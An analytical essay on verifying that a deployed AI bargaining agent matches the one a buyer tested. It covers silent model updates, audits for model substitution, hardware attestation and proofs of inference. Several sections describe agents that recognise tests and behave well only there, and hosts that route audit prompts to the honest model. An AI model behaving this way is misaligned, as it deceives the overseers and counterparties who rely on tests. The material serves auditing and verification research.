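The model behind a deployed agent may change even if the agent's owner never changes the settings. The owner's software usually requests a hosted model by name, and many of these names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten documented releases in nineteen months. An owner can avoid this by requesting a dated version, which the provider is supposed to leave unchanged. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a list of which version each alias currently points to.

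A dated model version is available only until the provider retires it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. A seller who had built her agent on that model through Anthropic had to change either the host or the model, and the buyer's old test would not cover the changed agent.

Choosing a dated model version also leaves the rest of the agent's configuration open to change. For example, Microsoft's Azure service by default runs OpenAI models with a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't apply. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third.

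The best-known early study of drift, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that they also repeated the same questions on the same version, and the answers differed only 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time, so chance alone could not explain the larger changes. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions. The study therefore showed that an update can change a model's behaviour, but did not show that providers make updates in secret.

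Later researchers have looked for changes in models whose names stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They had used an alias, which the provider could redirect to a different version of the model.

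*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a more surprising case, because it involves a dated version. The researchers used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt themselves. The evaluator strongly affected the agents in eight runs in May 2026 but had exactly zero effect in eight runs in June. The researchers confirmed that the model's name and their procedure had not changed, and concluded that only a silent update could plausibly explain the difference. However, this is a single case, and an unnoticed fault elsewhere in the system could also produce eight exact zeros. Chauvin and colleagues had tracked the same dated version from June to December 2025 without detecting a change.

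They also monitored many other models, which gives the best available estimate of how often such changes happen. They sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each a particular model on a particular host, for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely, from about 2.2 a year at the host Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

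No host confirmed a particular change, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. Chauvin and colleagues counted only large shifts in the model's probabilities, so they may have missed small ones. They also could not tell whether a shift came from a new model or new hardware, and they did not measure whether the changes would matter to someone using the model to bargain.

### How long a check stays good

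Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of 0.86 a year. The chance of at least one change is then 1.6 per cent in a week, 7 per cent in a month and 58 per cent in a year. If every change turned a firm agent into a flexible one, the match probability would fall below 94.4 per cent, the minimum needed to support a demand of 95, after about 24 days. It would fall below two-thirds, the minimum for a demand of 70, in a little under six months.

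Most technical changes to the model would probably leave an agent's price limit alone. But the agent can also change while the model stays the same, because its behavior depends on its owner's instructions, its memory and its tools. An agent that remembers its deals changes slightly after each one, so a buyer who tested it fifty negotiations ago tested a less experienced agent.

The age of a check is therefore a poor guide by itself to whether it still holds, and some events should trigger a new one. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers for regulators, with thresholds given only as examples. Developers would have to evaluate a model again after a large enough change in its abilities or in what it refuses to do. They would update its documentation if its answers to a standard set of prompts drifted, and log any change to components such as instructions, filters, tools or routing. A buyer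 could repeat his test after the same events. He would learn about changed components soonest, because they don't have to be measured first, but only if the seller and her host report them.

The seller can also protect her own commitment from accidents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that firms using hosted models automatically test each update and block any that fails. The seller could keep the old version running until the new one had rejected every offer below 70 in her tests, but only while the provider still offered the old version.

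*RADE* (2026) suggests testing each update on a fixed set of old requests and a fresh set of new ones, and measuring drift as the share of requests whose outcome changes. In the running example, the fixed set could be the 101 whole-number offers from 0 to 100. If the agent's limit fell from 70 to 60, ten outcomes would change, a drift of about 10 per cent. If the agent kept its limit of 70 but also began to accept exactly 10, only one outcome would change, a drift of about 1 per cent, even though this change could save the buyer 60 and the other only 10. *RADE* also warns that the measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, so an agent that still accepts 70 but now promises free delivery has a measured drift of zero.

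If a test is easy to repeat, the buyer can catch most accidental changes by running it again just before he makes his offer. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance of a change in the hour after the test is about one in 10,000.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that can tell a test from a real deal can pass the test and then behave differently in the deal, even if it has not changed in between. A seller has a reason to want such an agent. Suppose hers rejects any offer below 70 in what looks like a test but accepts any offer of 10 or more in what looks like a real deal. Buyers who trust the test offer 70, and she still sells to the occasional careless buyer who offers 40.

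The seller could secretly swap a firm agent for a flexible one after the test, but she would gain as much from a single agent that is firm in tests and flexible in deployment. The buyer could not guard against such an agent by confirming that every file was the same as in the test, or by having a neutral party hold the keys needed to change it. The agent follows a single policy throughout, and the buyer has seen only the part that applies to tests. If buyers come to expect such agents, however, a passed test stops persuading them, and they go back to offering 10.

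An owner could make an agent behave differently after testing, even without a sophisticated model, by instructing it to accept low offers only when it has access to a live payment account. The agent's behavior could also change without her intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The seller loses no money by refusing an offer of 50 in a simulation, so an agent that detected the simulation might hold out longer there than it would with real money at stake.

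Current models are fairly good at recognising tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier research found that frontier models can, when asked, distinguish test transcripts from real use with accuracy well above chance. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model expressed awareness of a test in roughly 9 per cent of the transcripts from one evaluation. It may have recognised more tests, since a model can notice a clue without mentioning it.

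Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed reasoning about being in a test and found that this changed how often models acted covertly. But in 2026 Knecht and colleagues found that a similar intervention had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Other work found effects that differed in size and direction between models. Most of this research concerns safety, and none of it measures how often a seller's agent would drop its price once it knew the deal was real.

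Running more tests gives the buyer only limited protection. Suppose the two-faced agent recognises nine tests in ten. If the buyer offers it 10 in 22 separate runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that it accepts at least once. But he may mistake two acceptances in 22 for the occasional lapses of a mostly firm agent, and that rate is well below the one in three that would make 10 the better offer. He would then offer 70 to an agent that would have taken 10. If all his tests share the same flaw, such as a missing delivery address, the agent may recognise every one of them.

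### Agents that cannot tell whether the deal is real

An agent that can't recognise a test may have a good reason to be firm even if nothing binds it. Suppose the seller's agent has no fixed limit and tries to earn her as much as possible. The buyer first offers 50 to a copy of the agent. He then makes a real offer of 70 if the copy refuses, or 10 if it accepts.

Now the agent receives an offer of 50 and doesn't know whether it is the copy. If the offer is real, accepting it gains the seller 40. If it is a test, accepting it costs her 60, because the real offer will then be 10 instead of 70. The agent does better to refuse if it thinks the chance of a test is more than 40 per cent. A buyer who follows his plan offers 50 only in tests, so the agent can be nearly certain that this is one. If he departs from the plan and makes a real offer of 50, the agent refuses that too, because it can't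 tell it from a test.

The seller benefits because her agent can't tell a test from a real deal, much as Schelling's bargainers benefit from having fewer options. If the agent could recognise a real deal, it would accept the 50, and a buyer who knew this would ignore the test. The argument also depends on the agent caring about the seller's real payoff even when the agent may be only a copy.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same assumption in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, where both agents watch a simulation of their own encounter before they act. Suppose agents play the partnership game for Susan and Roberto, who are each tempted to shirk. A single simulation doesn't stop the agents from shirking, because after watching it they know that they are real and that the other side can no longer react to what they do.

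The remedy is to let the simulated agents watch a simulation before they act, let the agents in that simulation do the same, and so on. To keep this from continuing forever, the device that runs the simulations rejects each request with a small probability, say 1 per cent, and agents whose request is rejected act immediately. Every agent can then count the simulations nested below it, but it can't tell whether it is in a simulation itself, and when it acts, the chance that it is real is only 1 per cent.

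Suppose each agent chooses high effort unless it has seen someone shirk in a simulation. A real agent that shirks gets 8 instead of 7. If the agent is in a simulation, the agents watching will shirk in turn, and its real counterpart will get 6 instead of 7. Shirking is therefore worthwhile only if the agent is more likely than not to be real. Otherwise, both agents choose high effort.

The agent must be uncertain how many simulations the device will run. If the device always ran three, an agent that had seen three would know the next run was real and would shirk.

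Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with a 99 per cent chance of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and reality to the last. The arrangement therefore has the drawbacks of repeated games as well as the benefits. Both agents shirking every time is still an equilibrium, and so are some unfair bargains. For example, one agent could insist on shirking whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten, while the other works. If a buyer and a seller used such a device to divide the 100, almost as wide a range of prices would be possible as with programs that read each other.

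Whether an agent can tell that it is being simulated depends on how much of the world it sees. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two donors who each want to give more if the other does. Each submits a program to a trusted third party, who runs the nested simulations and pays out the amounts the top-level programs choose. The programs receive only a list of numbers and return a number, so barring security flaws, they cannot tell which run is real. If the programs instead had to pay from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems for the simulations.

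The seller's agent may also be able to tell a test from a real sale. A program that receives a price and returns yes or no has almost no way to do so if it keeps no memory between runs. An agent that reads the buyer's website, checks the date and looks up a bank balance has many chances to notice that the test lacks something a real sale would have. A seller who wants buyers to trust a test may therefore benefit from giving the part of her agent that decides on the price fewer tools and less information.

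## Checking that the deployed agent is the tested one

Even a perfect test is of little use to the buyer if the seller can hand him one agent and deploy another. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines why highly capable AI systems might end up in conflicts that leave all of them worse off. Such systems might avoid these conflicts by giving each other copies of themselves to inspect. A reader asked how anyone would know that they had received a true copy. One of the authors replied that this was an important question and that, to their knowledge, none of the papers on programs that read each other really discussed it. The authors had assumed that very capable systems might solve the problem in ways people can't foresee, but such systems might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other.

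Customers of AI companies already face a smaller version of the problem. A host can save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and the customer sees only the replies. Researchers have developed several checks for these customers, which a buyer could also try on a seller's agent.

### Comparing samples of replies

The weakest checks use only the agents' text replies. If the buyer has kept a copy of the agent he tested and can send messages to the deployed one, he can collect replies from both and use a two-sample test to judge whether they could have come from the same source.

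In a version that Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, he compares replies two at a time and counts the positions where both have the same token (a word or part of a word). Suppose two replies from the tested agent match at 12 positions on average, two from the deployed agent match at 11, and one reply from each agent match at 9. The test statistic is 12 + 11 − 2 × 9 = 5, and it would be close to zero if the agents were the same. To check whether the 5 could be due to chance, he shuffles the replies between the two groups a thousand times and recalculates the statistic each time. If fewer than one shuffle in 20 gives 5 or more, he concludes that the agents differ.

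Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried such methods on compressed models, whose weights have reduced precision. The classifiers they trained to tell a compressed model's replies from the original's were right 48.7 to 51.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Similar classifiers can tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time.

The two-sample test worked better on larger models, but only if the host substituted the compressed model often enough. When one reply in five came from the compressed model, the test flagged a change about 5 per cent of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate.

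Honest hosts run the same model at different temperatures and with other different settings, which makes substitution harder to detect. In *API-TAIL*, a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to separate these differences from substitution. They measure how surprising each reply is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical output. A higher temperature makes the whole batch more surprising, so they first find the single temperature that best fits the batch. Replies from another model tend to stand out even after this adjustment. The method counts the replies that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising, and flags the batch if there are more of them than honest settings would normally produce.

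Mei and colleagues tested the method on real hosts. The table shows how often it detected substitution using 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B.

| Substitute and length of replies | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Previous Qwen release from an outside host, short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Previous Qwen release from an outside host, long | 19% | 69% | 98% |
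| Previous Qwen release from its developer, long | 0% | 0% | 7% |

False alarms stayed below 7 per cent for each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints, and an audit required less than 16 cents' worth of requests and a few minutes on a graphics processor. With the same allowance for honest variation, the two-sample test never detected 10 per cent substitution. But the new method needs a copy of the claimed model's weights, and it almost never detected the previous Qwen release when the developer hosted that release and the replies were long.

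A dishonest host can also try to recognise the audit. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the audit uses unusual prompts, the host could send those to the advertised model and everything else to the cheaper one. A seller could likewise use a firm agent when she suspects a test and a flexible one otherwise. She might also swap agents too rarely for the test to detect. In the earlier example of occasional checks, she deployed a flexible agent in only one deal in 60.

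A more basic problem is that the buyer can learn little about an agent's price limit from its ordinary replies. Two agents can run on the same model and write in the same style even if only one would accept a price of 50.

### Recomputing the replies

The buyer can check the model more reliably if the host also reveals the probability that the model gave each token. These probabilities depend closely on the weights, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest software check, although they vary slightly. But the buyer needs his own copy of the model, and the host has to cooperate. Of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025, four revealed no probabilities.

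If he also knows the random seed, he can work out which token the model should have chosen. The simplest check, running the agent again and looking for an identical reply, can fail because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention a case of one model producing 80 different replies to the same request over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most likely token. They therefore measure how far each token is from the expected one.

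Suppose the agent's next word will be either "reject", with a score of 3.0, or "accept", with a score of 1.0. A common way to choose at random is to add a random number to each score and take the word with the higher total. If the seed used to generate those numbers gives 0.2 for "reject" and 1.5 for "accept", the totals are 3.2 and 2.5, so the agent rejects. An auditor with the same seed may get 3.19 and 2.51 because of rounding. If the agent's reply was "accept", the total for that word is 0.68 too low, which is far more than rounding would explain. If the totals had been 3.20 and 3.19, rounding could have produced either word.

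In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. They could detect compression to 4 bits almost perfectly by averaging the shortfalls over 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

An auditor can apply this check to the real negotiation, which is a major advantage over a test before the sale. An agent that recognises tests gains nothing from behaving well only in them. But the auditor needs the weights, the seed and the complete instructions, including the price limit. If the agent runs on a closed model, probably only the model's developer has the weights.

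The audit result also comes too late to help the buyer decide what to offer. He would have to rely on a penalty that the seller pays if the agent fails the audit. The audit can't depend on his asking for it, because if he offers 50 and a secretly flexible agent accepts, he has saved 20 and has no reason to complain. Whoever holds the seller's deposit would therefore have to audit every deal.

A host can instead save compressed records of the model's internal calculations, called activation fingerprints. An auditor who has the weights computes his own fingerprints and compares them with the host's. Karvonen and colleagues could detect 4-bit compression this way from only two tokens. But a fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. The seller could type "I accept 50" herself, run the tested model over those words, and submit a valid fingerprint.

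*INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on computers around the world, combined fingerprints of this kind with a check on the choice of tokens. If a smaller model generates the text and the correct model only processes it afterwards, the correct model will assign near-zero probability to an unusual number of tokens. This check would probably expose a long forgery, but it may miss one as short as "I accept 50", because those few tokens may not be improbable under the correct model.

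### Looking for hidden instructions

The seller may not want to show anyone her agent's instructions, so researchers have also looked for signs of hidden instructions. Hosts often report how many tokens they processed, and *AgentProv* (2026) compares this number with the auditor's own count of the tokens he sent. If the host's number is consistently higher, something has added text to his messages. Five of the nine endpoints in the study had extra tokens. Three of these had only about one, and another had seven.

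*AgentProv* also tests models by their choice of tools. Those four endpoints passed this test, which fits the paper's earlier finding that hidden instructions of this size change a model's wording but not its choice of tools. Wording can reveal added instructions. One endpoint openly adds its own, and Mei and colleagues' method flagged it in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones.

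A change in the price limit would be much harder to detect. The instructions "reject below 70" and "reject below 40" are probably the same length in tokens, and agents following them would respond differently only to offers from 40 to 69. The buyer would learn more from one such offer than from analysing 200 replies about other things, but this is simulation again, and the seller can still change the agent afterwards.

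### Attestation by hardware

Hardware attestation lets the buyer check which software the agent is running without inferring it from the agent's replies. The agent runs in a sealed part of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to alter. The processor calculates a *hash* of the software, a short string that will almost certainly change if anything in the software does, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer can vouch for. The buyer supplies a fresh random number to include in the signed statement, so the seller can't reuse an old statement. The buyer then compares the hash with the one recorded when testing the agent.

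This protection slows a model only a little. Cai and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia H100 processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, it produced 943 tokens a second with the protection and 971 without it, a loss of about 3 per cent. With one request at a time, the loss was about 15 per cent.

With attestation, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. According to *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, its built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that extract secrets from physical traces such as timing. Attestation also ties both sides to particular chips.

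*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes an agent that offers an attestation during a conversation when a user asks a high-stakes question, such as whether to put all his savings into one speculative asset. The agent submits its intended reply with its request for an attestation, and a separate server adds the signed document to the conversation. The language model never writes the document, so the user doesn't have to worry that the model made it up or copied it incorrectly.

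A host's own signature is weaker evidence. *AEX* (2026) proposes that hosts sign each request together with its output, which would help customers who reach a model through intermediaries. It cites an audit of 187 research papers that found 17 unofficial services claiming to be compatible with official ones. But as Song points out, a signed receipt comes from the party that might be cheating. The seller can still sign a false description of her agent.

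### Proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. The host first publishes a *commitment* to the weights, which works like a hash and prevents the host from substituting other weights later. With each reply, the host supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that output from that input. A *zero-knowledge* proof does this without revealing the weights or other private data.

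The checker can verify the model's calculations without repeating them. These are largely matrix multiplications, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how a method called *sumcheck* verifies such a sum. In each round, the checker sends the host a random challenge, which halves the number of terms still in question. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and a host that began with a wrong total would almost certainly fail the check.

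Producing the proof takes the most computation. The table gives figures from Xia and colleagues, Song, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026). *Sable* also describes Anthropic's system FlashProve, which is a separate project from Song's FlashProve-Next. Each system ran on a single graphics processor, but the processors and the exact claims proved differ, so the speeds are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Reported proving time or speed | Hides the weights? |
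|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens in about 13 minutes | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion parameters | 450 seconds per proof | Intended, but not fully proved for this version |

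Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents, according to Solberg. That is a lot for an ordinary chat but negligible for a $70,000 sale, so cost need not stop a seller from using such proofs.

A more serious difficulty is that most of these systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because the rounding in ordinary inference is hard to handle in exact proofs. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely token 86.3 per cent of the time. The proof applies to the whole-number version, so the buyer has to test that version. If he tests the original and the seller deploys the whole-number version, the proof will be valid but will apply to an agent he hasn't tested.

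The systems also prove different things about a reply. Sable's proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices, which are generated from a seed that the seller can't pick. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token and shows that it is the most likely continuation of the preceding text. That would be enough for an agent that answers "accept" or "reject" in a single token, if the preceding text includes the instructions that the buyer tested.

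*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the lighter method recorded and committed to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds. The lighter method relies on assumptions about how well models can be told apart by their internal calculations, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography. A buyer who used the lighter method would need to know whether those assumptions hold when the seller is trying to deceive him.

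### A proof that tolerates one wrong word

Song's design comes closest to what the buyer needs, because its commitment covers the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. It also works with the model as it actually runs. To allow for rounding and limit the computation needed, it checks a random sample of the calculation. At the default setting, it is guaranteed to catch a host only if at least half of the calculation, weighted by compute, or at least half of the tokens break the rules.

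If half the tokens are wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss them is one in 2^105. Even a host that could make 2^64 attempts would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing. Song chose the threshold with cost-cutting hosts in mind, and replacing an expensive model with a cheap one changes nearly all of the calculation.

But a seller needs to change only one word. If her agent writes a 200-token reply and she changes "reject" to "accept", 105 random checks would find the altered token only about 41 per cent of the time. If they did find it, she could start again with a new proof. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and still doesn't guarantee that the checks will find one altered token. Song excludes small changes to the output from the system's protections.

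Leaving the price decision to a short program, as suggested earlier, would avoid this problem, and an exact proof about a comparison with 70 would take far less computation than one about billions of weights. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) recommends proofs of single facts over an agent's own assurances, because an assurance in ordinary language doesn't identify a precise statement or policy version, and anyone who can manipulate the agent's input may be able to make it give a false assurance. The seller could use such a proof to show that her stored minimum is at least 70 without revealing the exact figure. She would still have to show that the agent uses that figure when it answers.

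### When the check is valid but the price is still 10

If the seller attests that her agent runs on the model the buyer tested but doesn't disclose the agent's instructions, the buyer learns nothing about her price limit. So if he thinks only one seller in ten is firm, he still offers 10.

She can fix this without showing him the instructions by including them in the hash and letting him test an agent with that hash. If he finds that it rejects 69 and accepts 70, and the deployed agent has the same hash, he knows it has the same instructions. However, if the instructions have the agent look up today's minimum price in the seller's database, she could change the limit from 70 to 10 without changing the hash. The certificate therefore also has to cover any data that affects the price, or the agent must be unable to read new data before it answers.

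Even an attestation that covers every file doesn't stop the seller from reversing her agent's refusals. To prevent this, the sealed part of the processor could create a signing key that never leaves it and include the matching public key in the attestation. If the register or platform that transfers the asset accepts only sales signed with that key, the seller cannot complete a sale her agent has refused.

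The seller may also run several agents. Attestation shows that a particular agent is running, but not that it is the only one. She could have one attested agent that refuses anything below 70 and another, on a different machine, that will sell the same house for 10. If the buyer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that an offer of 10 will eventually reach the second agent, he offers 10. A cryptographic proof has the same weakness. In the discussion of Clifton and colleagues' post, another reader raised a similar worry, that the other side might have to keep track of every copy of a system, even offline ones.

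Giving the committed agent sole control of the asset is easier than checking how many other agents the seller has. A house has one title, so if the land registry accepted only that agent's key, the seller's other agents couldn't sell the house until the key expired. This works less well for a seller with a thousand identical software licences. The buyer doesn't care which licence he gets, so the committed agent would need control over all of them, or at least over every sale to him.

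### What a certificate must cover

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes a deployed agent by listing its parts, with a separate hash for each: the model, the instructions, the tools, the sources it retrieves information from, the supporting software, and any program that edits its output. An auditor compares the expected list with the one observed in deployment. If only the instructions have changed, only their hash differs, so the auditor can identify the change even if the agent's replies still look fine.

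A buyer in the running example needs more than this list, because a seller can keep every part the same and still sell for less through another route. The table lists what a sufficient certificate would have to cover and what could go wrong if it didn't.

| The certificate must cover | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The weights, their precision and the rule for choosing tokens | The host runs a different or less consistent model |
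| Instructions, memory, tools and any data that affects the price | The seller lowers the limit without changing the model |
| The software between the agent and the buyer | A program or a person turns "reject" into "accept" |
| A test of this exact configuration | The buyer can identify the agent but doesn't know its limit |
| The whole period until the offer expires | The seller swaps the agent after the check |
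| Sole authority to sell to this buyer | The seller reverses the refusal or uses another agent |

If a short program decides the price and holds the only signing key, the certificate can be much simpler, because the buyer needs assurance only about the program, its key and the terms it checks. An attestation covering a few readable lines of code would be more useful to the buyer than a proof about a 400-billion-parameter model whose owner can overrule the result.

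The first standards for commerce between software agents dealt mainly with identity and permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, lets a user sign a mandate that sets conditions on a purchase, such as a maximum price. The other side can check that the user granted this authority, but the mandate doesn't establish which policy the agent follows, and the user can sign a more generous mandate later. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for agents on the Ethereum blockchain, includes a registry where outside checkers can record their findings, which may rest on hardware attestation or zero-knowledge proofs, but it lets the checkers decide what to check. As first published, neither standard required evidence that the deployed agent is the tested one and that its owner can't sell except through it.
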